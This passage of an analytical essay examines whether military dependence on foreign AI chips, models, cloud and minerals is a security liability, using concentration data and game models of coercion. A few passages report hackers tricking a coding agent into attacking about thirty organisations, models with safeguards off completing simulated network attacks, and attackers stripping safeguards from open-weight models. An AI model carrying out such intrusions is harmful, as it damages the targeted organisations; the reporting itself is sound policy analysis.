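# Military AI and dependence on foreign chips, models and materials: is interdependence a security liability?

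## The AI supply chain and what it means to depend on it

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of machine-learning software by armed forces and intelligence agencies, for example to sort intercepted messages, pick out targets in drone footage or break into computer networks. This software needs a lot of compute, or processing power, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Hardly any state produces all of the software and hardware at home. A European defence ministry that wants an assistant for its intelligence analysts might rent a language model from an American company. The model would run on chips designed by another American company and made by a Taiwanese one, using machines from the Netherlands and materials from Chinese refineries. The ministry gets a better system than it could build alone, but several foreign governments gain influence over whether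 it keeps working. Governments and scholars disagree about whether this trade-off makes a country safer.

Dependence is reliance on a foreign supplier for something that would be costly or slow to replace. Interdependence is mutual dependence. For example, an American chip designer needs a Taiwanese factory to make its chips, and the factory needs the designer's orders. Interdependence is asymmetric when one side would lose more than the other if trade between them stopped. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that one state can block access to it.

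### What armed forces get from AI

The best public measurements concern cyber operations. In November 2025 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that hackers, whom it linked with high confidence to the Chinese state, had tricked its coding agent into attacking about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the output by hand because some findings were false. Later tests suggest that AI systems have become more capable. In July 2026 British and American government testers reported results from a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, completed the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. Woodward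 and Rogoyski add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, so a country can do much to defend itself without a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

Armed forces are clearly adopting AI for intelligence analysis, command and control, and targeting, but the benefit is less clear. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, reports that they increasingly build commercial language models into systems for all three, on top of commercial cloud services, but does not cover how useful the systems are in battle. The war in Ukraine has shown what cheap, disposable drones can do, but it is harder to say how much of that is due to AI rather than the drones themselves. Military logistics, such as forecasting spare parts and routing supplies, resembles what large civilian firms do with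 the same kind of software, so a gain is plausible, but the comparison does not show how large it is. Outside cyber operations, then, states are to a large extent buying AI because they expect it to be useful, without firm evidence that it is.

### From refined minerals to models

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) treat the chain as a network of organisations, in which one is upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. They identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and they call the result incomplete because such documents omit private deals. The gap is presumably larger for military contracts.

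To compare the layers, Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies one measure to as many of them as the data allow, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. It adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares *s*:

HHI = 10,000 × Σ *s*ᵢ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal suppliers score 2,500. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

The chain starts with refined minerals. Gallium is used in specialised chips for defence electronics, telecommunications and high-performance computers, and China produced 99% of the world's primary (newly extracted) supply in 2025, according to *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey data sheet (Schnebele, 2026). Much of this dependence does not show up in import statistics. Only 18% of the gallium metal that the United States imported between 2021 and 2024 came directly from China, while 44% came from Canada and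 Germany. Neither country currently extracts gallium, so they export metal that they refined or recycled after it was extracted elsewhere, most likely in China.

China also dominates the refining of rare earths, the metals in strong permanent magnets, though less than it did. The International Energy Agency's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), a summary of its yearly outlook, reports that the top refiner's share fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025. For other minerals, the average share held by each mineral's leading refining country rose to 72% in 2025, according to Mining Digital's *IEA*.

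Geology explains little of China's dominance in minerals. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) records that China was the leading producer of 39 minerals in 2023 but held much smaller shares of world reserves. For graphite, Akimitsu puts China's share at 32% of reserves and 93% of processing. Other countries could build refineries, but that takes years, and a dominant refiner can undercut newcomers until they give up.

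These markets are small. The United States imported about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025. Akimitsu shows why spending little on an input doesn't make it safe to depend on. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ%. When θ is tiny, the price hardly matters, and the main risk is having none of the input at all. Rare earths make up less than 1% of a car's value, but some carmakers suspended production in 2025 when Chinese export controls delayed deliveries.

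Among the machines that make chips, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print the finest circuit patterns, and the Dutch company ASML is their only supplier. According to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, ASML took $27.5 billion of a $136.2 billion equipment market, about a fifth. Three American firms and one Japanese firm complete the top five, so the overall market figures do not show that EUV machines are a chokepoint.

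According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), large American companies design most AI chips, with Nvidia in the lead and AMD and Broadcom also prominent. Akimitsu puts the largest firm's share of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, at about 86%. Three companies hold 74% of the market for chip-design software.

Fabrication happens mostly on Taiwan, an island that China claims. TSMC held a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). The next largest, Samsung of South Korea and SMIC of China, held 5.9% and 5.4%, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026). These figures cover both old and new kinds of chip. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 92%, but that figure comes from a 2021 source, and some American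 plants have started production since.

An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply all of it. Joining the memory to the processor is a separate step, called advanced packaging, and TSMC does about 90% of that too. A second source of processors would therefore be of limited use if TSMC still had to package them.

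The finished chips go into data centres. Three companies hold 63% of the cloud market, where customers rent computing power instead of owning it. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together account for about 90% of the compute behind frontier models. Models come from many developers. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample, and American organisations released 68.

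| Layer | Where the leading suppliers are | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium production | China | 9,804 |
| Graphite processing | China | 8,649 |
| Rare-earth refining | China | 8,100 in 2024; about 7,200 at the 2025 share |
| EUV lithography machines | Netherlands | 10,000 |
| Contract chip fabrication | Taiwan | about 5,300, from the 2026 shares |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | 4,174 |
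| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | 8,100 |
| Cloud, by firm | United States | 1,410 |
| Models, by firm (usage) | United States, China | about 1,150 |
| Models, by country of developer | United States, China | 5,539 |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest for cloud and models and severe for the physical inputs. Some of that contrast arises because the mineral figures are calculated by country and the cloud figure by firm. For a defence ministry the country is usually the right unit, because a single government can give orders to all the firms on its territory. The three big cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) are all American, and squaring their joint share gives a concentration score of almost 4,000. The score for models goes from about 1,150 by firm to 5,539 by country, though one figure measures usage and the other releases. A ministry that splits its purchases among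 three American suppliers is protected against a bankruptcy or a price rise, but hardly at all against action by the US government.

### Denial, compromise and surveillance

A foreign supplier can harm a customer through denial, compromise or surveillance. Denial means that the supplier or its government withholds the good or service. Compromise means that the good arrives, but someone has altered it to fail, mislead or leak information. Surveillance means that the supplier learns things from the customer's normal use, without any alteration. For example, a company that hosts a model can read the questions that an intelligence service types into it.

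The risks of foreign dependence vary by input. Gallium supplies can run out, but the material cannot be used for surveillance. Chips may fail to arrive or may contain hidden faults. A hosted model runs on the computers of its developer or a cloud company, which exposes the customer to denial of access, compromise and surveillance. Anyone can download an open-weight model's numerical parameters and run it without the developer. Once a ministry has the file on its own machines, the developer can neither switch the model off nor read the queries. But the developer may have trained the model to behave in ways nobody has noticed, and may withhold later versions.

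Protecting against one harm can increase another. A European ministry worried about losing access to American models can download a Chinese open-weight model, but this reduces the risk of denial while increasing the risk of compromise. A stockpile of chips helps against an embargo but does not protect against faults already in the chips.

### Sensitivity and vulnerability

How much a country imports does not determine how much a cut-off would hurt it. The standard treatment is Keohane and Nye's *Power and interdependence* (2012), a book on international relations first published in 1977. They use the word "interdependence" only for ties that would be harmful to disrupt. A country that imports all its oil is more dependent on those imports than a country that imports furs and perfume of equal value.

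Keohane and Nye distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is a country's exposure to harm from outside before it changes its policies, and vulnerability is the exposure that remains after it has changed them. Suppose two countries each import 35% of their oil and the price jumps. At first they suffer about equally. If one can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is more vulnerable, despite importing the same share. A country that is hit hard at first but adapts quickly can even be more sensitive than another yet less vulnerable. Keohane and Nye argue that vulnerability matters more for political power, since a threat loses much of its force once the target can adjust. They also warn that being less vulnerable gives a country only potential power, because the weaker side may care more about the issue and tolerate more harm.

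One of their examples is bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The United States imported about 85% of its supply, but they write that this alone did not make it vulnerable, because vulnerability also depended on how long substitutes would take to obtain and how much they would cost. The same caution applies to gallium, a by-product of bauxite processing. The United States imports all of its gallium, and Schnebele finds no effective substitute for gallium compounds in many defence applications. But countries that no longer extract gallium still have plant for an estimated 100,000 kilograms a year, about five times American consumption. Akimitsu also cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the world's current gallium output if refiners installed the equipment to recover it. So the sensitivity is high, but the vulnerability depends largely on how long the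 new equipment would take and whether governments would pay to keep it running when Chinese gallium is cheaper.

### How fast each layer fails

A provider can cut off access to a hosted model immediately. When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company disabled them for every customer worldwide at short notice. A country can lose access to rented computing power in a foreign data centre just as quickly. Replacing it at home is slow if the country lacks spare data centres, because new ones need electricity. Akimitsu reports that a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years for a grid connection.

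Chips that a country already owns and houses keep working for years after an embargo, but the country falls behind if it can't add newer ones. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that accelerators lose value quickly because more efficient generations replace them, while the building around them stays useful. The compute used to train leading models has doubled roughly every six months. If that pace held, a stock of chips just large enough for a leading training run on the day of the embargo would provide only a sixteenth of the compute needed for one two years later. An armed force that only runs finished models would be affected much later than one that trains its own.

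A mineral shortage affects factories once stocks run out, and armies later, because chips finished before the shortage keep working. American users of gallium held 3,400 kilograms at the end of 2025, or about nine weeks' supply, given that they consumed about 19,000 kilograms that year. Schnebele gives no figure for a government stockpile. An end to sales of EUV machines would take longest to affect a defence ministry, because machines already in factories can keep printing chips as long as parts and servicing last.

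How quickly a loss takes effect is a poor guide to how hard it is to repair. A ministry that loses a hosted model overnight can switch to a weaker open-weight one if it has prepared the hardware. In the July 2026 cyber tests, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it six or seven times. A country that loses access to EUV machines may notice no effect for several years, but it has no other supplier.

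## The argument that dependence is a liability, and the replies to it

People who think that foreign AI inputs make a country less safe usually reason along the same lines, though few of them set out every step. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI gives armed forces and intelligence agencies a military advantage.
2. Getting that advantage takes inputs that foreign firms or governments control.
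3. The suppliers, or their governments, can deny or compromise those inputs.
4. They will sometimes have reason to do so.
5. The buyer's fallbacks (whatever it can still use after a cut-off) are too slow or too weak.
6. So dependence is a security liability.

All five premises are empirical, but they need different kinds of evidence. Evidence on the military advantage comes from tests of AI systems and battlefield records. Market shares and trade data show who controls the inputs. A supplier's ability to deny access depends largely on what its government may legally order, while laboratory tests can show whether someone could alter a chip or a model without the buyer noticing. Motives are harder to establish because governments seldom publish their real reasons, so researchers infer them from past cut-offs, statistics on trade and war, and formal models such as the one in *International Power*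 (Liu and Yang, 2025), where uneven dependence on imports gives one country leverage over another. The best evidence on fallbacks is what buyers managed to do after they lost a supplier.

"Liability" can mean a weakness that an opponent could exploit, or something the country would be safer without. The premises are enough to establish a liability in the first sense but not the second, because they leave out what the country gains from the foreign supply and what replacing it would cost.

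### Where the argument comes from

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how trade gives countries power, using Nazi Germany's trade with eastern Europe as a leading case. He distinguished a supply effect from an influence effect. The supply effect is the strength a country gains from its imports, which it can protect by stockpiling and by trading with partners it trusts. The influence effect comes from the power to stop trading. If a small country sells much of its output to a large one and could not easily find other buyers, it has reason to please the large one even if nobody threatens it. Germany paid its eastern European suppliers more than the world price, which made the German market harder to give up, but Hirschman denied that influence required such subsidies. In the same book, he measured how far a country's trade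 depended on a few partners, using a forerunner of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index.

The economist Barry Eichengreen, in a column on interest.co.nz, sees the supply effect today in stockpiles of rare earths and efforts to make more semiconductors at home. A buyer of foreign AI faces both effects. American chips make the United Arab Emirates stronger, for example, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that the conditions of access included limits on its cooperation with China. The United States gained that influence without cutting off supply to anyone.

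While Hirschman was concerned with what happens when trade stops, the political scientist Joanne Gowa, in "Bipolarity, Multipolarity, and Free Trade" (1989) and later work, examined the military effects of successful trade. Trade lets both partners produce more with the same labour and capital, and either government can turn the gain to military use. This effect on the partner's military power is a security externality, because the trading firms have no reason to consider it. It helps a country if the partner is an ally and harms it if the partner is a rival, so Gowa expected governments to trade more freely with their allies. The evidence for this is mixed. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether alliances increase trade. The externality is easier to see with AI chips than with trade in general, since an army can use the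 chips directly.

Gowa's reasoning matters for premise 4 because it identifies a motive other than coercion for withholding chips. A government that wants a concession will resume supply if the buyer gives in, but one that wants to keep a rival's army weak has no reason to resume, whatever the buyer offers.

Hirschman and Gowa looked mainly at trade between pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at networks. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. Businesses build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. For a buyer, these amount to surveillance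 and denial. The theory does not cover compromise, although Farrell and Newman mention fears that telecommunications equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE had built-in weaknesses.

Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did by 2016. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury compelled SWIFT to hand over data for tracing terrorist finance, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect sanctioned Iranian banks. American agencies also collected vast amounts of data from the internet, but the United States did not shut other countries out of it. Farrell and Newman say this was because several administrations thought an open internet served American interests, and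 because no agency had the power to make internet companies exclude others.

A government therefore needs suitable laws and agencies as well as a hub on its territory. If hubs lie in several countries, their governments have to cooperate. This matters for AI because the US government could restrict Anthropic's models on its own, but it can't stop sales of EUV machines unless the Netherlands agrees or gives in.

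### The argument applied to AI

Woodward and Rogoyski treat frontier models as a new chokepoint, whose hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. They argue that access to these models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, that the producing state can revoke it, and that most countries could replace it only in part. They also argue that a cut-off would hurt defenders more than attackers. Attackers can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, or misuse closed ones through ordinary commercial accounts, as the hackers whom Anthropic caught in 2025 did. A hospital or ministry that obeys an export rule loses its best tools and still faces attackers with tools nearly as good. Woodward and Rogoyski call this exposure prospective and expect it to grow as models improve.

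Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* (June 2026) makes a broader version of the argument. It defines AI coercion as the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another country. The targets could include power grids, banks and hospitals as well as armed forces, and the coercer could be a state, a company or even a single owner. A company might act for its own reasons or because its home government forces it to.

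Countries have depended on foreign oil for decades, but Just Security argues that dependence on foreign AI would be worse because a handful of companies control AI, while commodities mostly have many sellers and few chokepoints. Farrell and Newman similarly wrote in 2019 that the oil market was too diversified to have a single point of control. Conflict with Iran has since weakened this contrast by disrupting the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's daily oil and gas supply. The International Energy Agency called the result the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Having several oil suppliers helped a buyer little if all their tankers used the same strait. A chokepoint of this kind may not show up in market shares for AI either, for example if two chip designers ship from the same island.

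### Is the advantage real, and does control last?

The argument that dependence is a liability assumes that AI is militarily useful, so doubts about its usefulness weaken the argument. These doubts are reasonable for most military uses, which lack good measurements, but less so for cyber operations. Woodward and Rogoyski consider that AI's cyber capability may level off, which would let countries manage with older models for longer. They think it imprudent to plan on that, because British tests recorded a nearly sixfold improvement in eighteen months. They do concede that money spent on basic security for critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than money spent on training models.

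Another reply is that foreign control will not last. Keohane and Nye, as Farrell and Newman recount, accepted that the United States looked like the hub of many networks, but they expected other hubs to emerge and other countries to form the links they lacked with one another. Farrell and Newman answer that important networks have become more centralised over time. AI models, the layer of the supply chain that is easiest to copy, give some support to Keohane and Nye. Many organisations now develop them, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that China's models have come significantly closer to American ones in performance over the past year. Chip fabrication supports Farrell and Newman, since it has become more concentrated, with TSMC's share of the contract market at a record high.

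Controls on things that are easy to copy also tend to fail. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in the 1990s, American law treated strong encryption like a weapon and limited its sale abroad. Researchers published the methods anyway, open-source programmers spread them, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski see a parallel with open-weight models but think buyers should still be concerned. Even a control that fails after two years keeps buyers from the best systems until then, and the models may improve a great deal in that time. The parallel does not extend to EUV machines, which cannot be copied and shared like software.

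### Would a supplier really cut off its customers?

The traditional reply to premise 4 is that cutting off a customer hurts the supplier too. Joseph Nye has argued that in cyberspace, states whose economic and information systems are entangled are less likely to launch attacks that would damage themselves. American AI laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and American chip designers need Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Chinese minerals. A government that withholds any of these has to consider what others might withhold in return.

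This restraint is real but limited. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that commercial interest did not prevent the June 2026 restrictions. A government department made the decision while the company bore much of the loss, and mutual dependence restrains decision-makers only as far as they care about the loss. Many countries also have nothing to withhold. Just Security advises countries that can manage it to become indispensable at some stage of the supply chain, as the Netherlands already is, but most countries cannot do this, at least not soon. Fear of retaliation should deter a total embargo more than a delayed licence or a cap on quantities, which the other side may not think worth a trade war.

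Liberal scholars hold that trade promotes peace by making war more costly. Realists hold that interdependence is a vulnerability, and that a state may try to escape it by seizing the resources and markets it needs. *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder, 2015) reviews this dispute and acknowledges considerable evidence for both views. Dale Copeland tried to settle it in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). He argued that a dependent state has reason to keep the peace while it expects trade to continue, but that the same dependence becomes a reason to fight if it expects trade to stop. Japan, for example, relied on American oil, lost access to it in the summer of 1941 and attacked the United States that December.

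On this view, a chip embargo holds back a rival's armed forces but also removes one of the rival's reasons to avoid war. A government that wants trade to keep the peace must therefore convince its rival that supplies will continue, which is difficult if it has just restricted them.

Copeland's view may differ less from the liberal view than it appears to. The trade a country would lose in a war is always future trade, and the loss restrains a government only if the government foresees it. Copeland's practical lesson still holds, though. Current trade volumes can be a poor guide to restraint, because two countries may trade heavily today while both expect to stop.

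### Coercion drives customers away

Farrell and Newman themselves give another reason for restraint. A hub is valuable to the country that hosts it because others use it, and each time that country exploits it, the others have more reason to leave. They give several examples. Before the First World War, Germany developed wireless in response to Britain's dominance of undersea telegraph cables. When the United States initially cut ZTE off from its suppliers, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. After Western governments threatened to exclude Russia from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

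Hirschman came to a similar view in *Beyond asymmetry* (Hirschman, 2009), an essay first printed in 1978. He criticised his 1945 book for describing the imbalance between countries without asking what happens next. He argued that a dependent country cares more about the relationship than the dominant one does because it has more at stake, so it will often work harder to escape than the dominant country will to keep it dependent.

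Satellite navigation supports this reply but also shows its limits. The United States degraded the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China all built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost that Woodward and Rogoyski put in the tens of billions of dollars. The possibility of denial was enough to make customers leave, but leaving was slow. Europe's system, Galileo, began offering services only in 2016. A supplier therefore has good reason not to deny service if it cares about its position in fifteen years' time, but much less reason if it is trying to win a war this year, and its customers have no alternative in the meantime.

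### Self-sufficiency also has a price

Even if all five premises are true, a country may be safer with a foreign system that it might lose than with a worse one of its own. A simple comparison shows when. Let *C* be the capability that the foreign system provides, *F* the capability of the fallback after a cut-off, *S* the capability of a home-built system, and *p* the chance that the foreign system is unavailable when the country needs it. If *C* is greater than *F*, buying abroad gives more capability on average when

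(1 − *p*)*C* + *pF* > *S*, or equivalently *p* < (*C* − *S*) / (*C* − *F*).

In the July 2026 cyber tests, the best closed models succeeded about 6.5 times in ten, and Kimi K3, a possible fallback, succeeded one time in ten. On these rough numbers, if a country could build a model that succeeded three times in ten, buying would be better unless the chance of a cut-off exceeded about 64% (3.5/5.5). If the home-built model were no better than Kimi K3, buying would never give less capability, however unreliable the supplier.

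The calculation favours dependence in some respects. A hostile supplier would choose the worst moment, so *p* has to be the chance of a cut-off during a war or crisis, which may be far higher than in an ordinary year. The formula also leaves out the risk that supplies are compromised and any concessions the buyer makes under threat while supplies continue. In other respects it favours the home-built system, because it ignores that system's cost and assumes that it cannot be cut off, which is false if it runs on imported chips. Even so, the calculation shows that a buyer with a good fallback can accept a high risk of denial in exchange for better performance until a cut-off.

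### Rivals, allies and single suppliers

Warnings about "dependence" often conflate three claims about what is dangerous: depending on a rival, depending on an ally, and depending on any single supplier. A country can have good reason to accept one claim and reject another.

Depending on a rival is the clearest danger. By Gowa's reasoning, a rival gains from the buyer's weakness even if it extracts no concession, and its motive to cut off supply is strongest in a war between the two, when the buyer most needs the goods. A rival also has more reason than other suppliers to tamper with what it sells. Its own dependence on the buyer is the main restraint, so the danger is greatest where the dependence is one-sided.

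An ally, by contrast, normally benefits from the buyer's strength and has reason to keep supplying it. The risk comes from disputes over other matters, rules aimed at somebody else, and shortages in which the ally serves its own forces first. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms, and the French finance minister objected that the United States was not the world's "economic policeman". Allied customers also lost Anthropic's models in June 2026, when the company complied with a rule that covered foreigners in general. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States. An ally is less likely than a rival to cut off supply, but a cut-off may do as much damage, because countries tend to buy things from allies that they would never buy from a rival. Assurances of continued supply make sense between allies,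 whereas a rival's promises would be worth little in a war.

Depending on a single supplier is risky even if nobody wishes the buyer harm, so this claim does not need premise 4. A factory can burn down, or a supplier can go out of business. Woodward and Rogoyski note that frontier AI companies have borrowed far ahead of their earnings, and that some could fail if investors lost confidence. A third party can also interrupt supply, as China could by blockading Taiwan, regardless of what TSMC and the Taiwanese government wanted. Relying on a single domestic supplier is risky too. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs American national-security agencies to adapt models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems, even though the leading closed models are American.

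A remedy for one of these dangers can leave the others in place or make them worse. An army that replaces several Chinese refiners with one Canadian refinery no longer depends on a rival but now depends on a single plant. Buying from several friendly countries addresses all three dangers, but this is possible only if several of them make the product, and only one makes EUV machines.

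## Game models of threats, cut-offs and diversification

A supplier has less reason to threaten a cut-off when the buyer has a good fallback, because the buyer has less to fear. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suits this problem. A small game is enough to work out how much a supplier can extract with a threat and when the buyer should believe it. Economists have published larger models that add more countries, economies of scale and government policy.

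### How much a threat can extract

Suppose that a foreign input is worth *v* to a buyer, over and above its price. If supply stops, the buyer's fallback gives it a fraction *f* of that value. For simplicity, treat the supplying firm and its government as one player. The game has four moves:

1. The buyer may spend money on a better fallback.
2. The supplier demands a concession that would cost the buyer *c*, and threatens to stop supply if the buyer refuses.
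3. The buyer concedes or refuses.
4. After a refusal, the supplier stops supply or backs down.

Game theorists solve such games from the last move backwards, because at each move the players look ahead to what would follow.

At the last move the buyer has already refused, so the supplier has to ask whether stopping supply is still worthwhile. It would lose *k*, which covers lost sales and any retaliation. It might gain *d* because denial weakens the buyer, which is valuable if the buyer is a military rival. It might also gain *r* in reputation, because other customers would take its next threat more seriously. The threat is credible, meaning that the supplier would really carry it out, if

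*d* + *r* > *k*.

If the threat is not credible, the buyer can safely refuse, however much it depends on the input. If it is credible, the buyer keeps *v* − *c* by conceding and *fv* by refusing, so it concedes as long as

*c* ≤ (1 − *f*)*v*.

The most a buyer would concede is therefore (1 − *f*)*v*, the value that its fallback doesn't replace. If the buyer thinks the supplier will carry out the threat only with probability *q*, it would concede at most *q*(1 − *f*)*v*.

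The buyer must also believe that supplies will continue if it concedes. After a concession the supplier has no reputation for toughness to gain by stopping supply, but it would still gain *d*. Leaving aside any damage to its reputation for honesty, it will keep its word only if *d* is less than *k*. Coercion therefore works only if

*d* < *k* < *d* + *r*.

The threat is empty if *k* is higher than this, and if *k* is lower, the supplier prefers denial to anything it could get by bargaining and then keeping its word. Gowa's reasoning suggests that a military rival may well be in the low-*k* position. Daniel Drezner's 1999 model of sanctions has a similar implication. According to *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Drezner showed that adversaries have reasons to impose sanctions whether or not the sanctions are likely to succeed, which helps explain why governments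 use them so often despite their poor record.

Gurney and colleagues object that models of this kind treat the target country as a single rational actor. In their own model, the foreign state puts pressure on the target's government both directly and through firms and civil society, and the government turns from compliant to defiant once it recognises what the foreign state is doing. A government that would lose an election by giving in might refuse a demand far below (1 − *f*)*v*, so the formula gives an upper limit on concessions, not a prediction of them.

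### When a better fallback is worth its cost

In this invented example, an input is worth 100 to the buyer, and the existing fallback would preserve 40% of that value. By spending 25 in advance, the buyer can raise the share preserved to 80%. Without the investment, the buyer would lose 60 in a cut-off, and a credible threat could extract up to the same amount. The investment reduces both figures to 20. It therefore saves the buyer up to 40 if the supplier stops supply or makes a credible threat, and nothing if the supplier does neither.

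Let *p* be the probability of a cut-off. On average the investment pays if

0.4*v* × *p* > 25.

If the input is worth *v* = 100, *p* must exceed 62.5%. If it is worth 200 and the better fallback still costs 25, the threshold falls to 31.25%.

| Value of the input | Largest concession without the investment | Largest concession with it | The investment pays if the chance of a cut-off exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
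| 50 | 30 | 10 | never pays |
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 62.5% |
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 31.25% |
| 500 | 300 | 100 | 12.5% |

A buyer that gives in to a threat avoids a cut-off but can lose just as much as it would have in one. So *p* should include the chance of a successful threat, and a history of uninterrupted supply does not prove that a fallback would have been a waste of money. A fallback can also repay its cost even if the buyer never uses it, because the supplier has to ask for less.

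A defence ministry could roughly estimate some of these quantities. Contractors' bids would show what a better fallback costs, and tests would show how well a substitute performs. The military value of the input is harder to estimate. The probability of a cut-off is harder still, because it depends on what a foreign government would do in a crisis that has not happened, which cannot be calculated. But the ministry can use the game to work out how precise its guess needs to be. If the input is worth 500, the ministry only has to decide whether the risk is above or below one in eight.

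A buyer's fallback depends partly on its ability to rearrange its own production. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example in which one country disrupts another's supply chain. If the target does not respond strategically, the first country's power over it is 7/6 on the paper's measure. If the target reroutes its supplies to minimise that power, the figure falls by more than 80%, to 2/11. An estimate of vulnerability that ignores the target's response could therefore be much too high.

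### Mutual dependence

A buyer can protect itself, up to a point, by providing something the supplier needs, because the possibility of retaliation raises *k* and makes a cut-off less likely. If this lowered *p* from 70% to 30% in the example where the input is worth 100, the better fallback would save only 12 on average and would no longer be worth 25.

Few countries can do this through ordinary trade. In *Economic Power in International Trade*, Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) used data on eighty economies and fifty industries to simulate a complete halt in trade between each of 3,160 pairs of countries. They measured each country's loss as a share of its own economic activity. In the median pair, one country lost more than four times as much as the other, and only one pair in seven was close to balanced. The United States was less vulnerable than all 79 of its partners, and China was less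 vulnerable than all of its partners except the United States. If Canada or Mexico stopped trading with the United States, it would lose about a tenth of its economic activity, while the United States would lose about 1% or less.

The main reason is size, since the same loss in dollars is a smaller share of a larger economy. But data divided into only fifty industries can't reveal most chokepoints. The Netherlands looks like a minor partner of the United States in such data, although no other country could replace its EUV machines. The simulations also hold prices fixed, so they describe the first shock, not the effects after several years of adjustment. They suggest that a typical buyer of American AI can't count on general trade to restrain the United States.

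The supplier can invest in a fallback too, which lowers *k*. If two countries each build substitutes for what they buy from the other, a cut-off would do less damage to either, but both would have less reason to avoid one. Whether they are safer depends on which effect is larger. In the example, a better fallback reduces the buyer's loss in a cut-off from 60 to 20, so its average loss still falls unless a cut-off becomes at least three times as likely.

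### Contests with one winner

The example assumes that a fallback 80% as good is worth 80% as much. This is plausible for forecasting spare parts or translating intercepted messages, but it may be badly wrong for a contest where only the better system counts.

Suppose the input is worth 100 only if it puts the buyer's system ahead of an opponent's. If the opponent's system is 90% as good as the foreign one, a fallback at 80% loses, just as one at 40% would. Investing in the better fallback then gains nothing, and a supplier that could credibly threaten a cut-off could extract the full 100. If the opponent's system is only 60% as good, the 80% fallback wins where the 40% one would lose. In a cut-off it saves 100 instead of 40, so the investment is worth its cost whenever the chance of a cut-off is above 25%.

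A winner-take-all contest can therefore make diversification either pointless or much more valuable, depending on the opponent. Models of an AI race treat AI as a whole as one such contest, but armed forces use AI for many tasks, and the assumption probably fits some much better than others.

### Threats that cover several goods

The small game assumes that the supplier has power. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains where that power might come from. It defines a hegemon as a country that can coordinate threats by many suppliers, including foreign ones that do business with its firms. If the US government can make chip companies, cloud companies and banks all refuse the same foreign customer, it has far more power over that customer than a single American chip company does.

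Their model starts from trade that relies on trust. A firm orders inputs, receives them and then either pays or cheats. A cheated supplier refuses the firm's future orders, so the firm pays only if it values those future supplies more than the gain from cheating. In another invented example, a firm could gain 10 by cheating a chip supplier but would lose future chips worth 8, so the supplier won't deliver on those terms. The firm would gain 4 and lose 12 by cheating its bank. The hegemon then arranges for both suppliers to refuse a firm that cheats either. If the firm is going to cheat at all, it may as well cheat both, which gains 14 but loses 20. It therefore stays honest, and the chip supplier can now sell to it.

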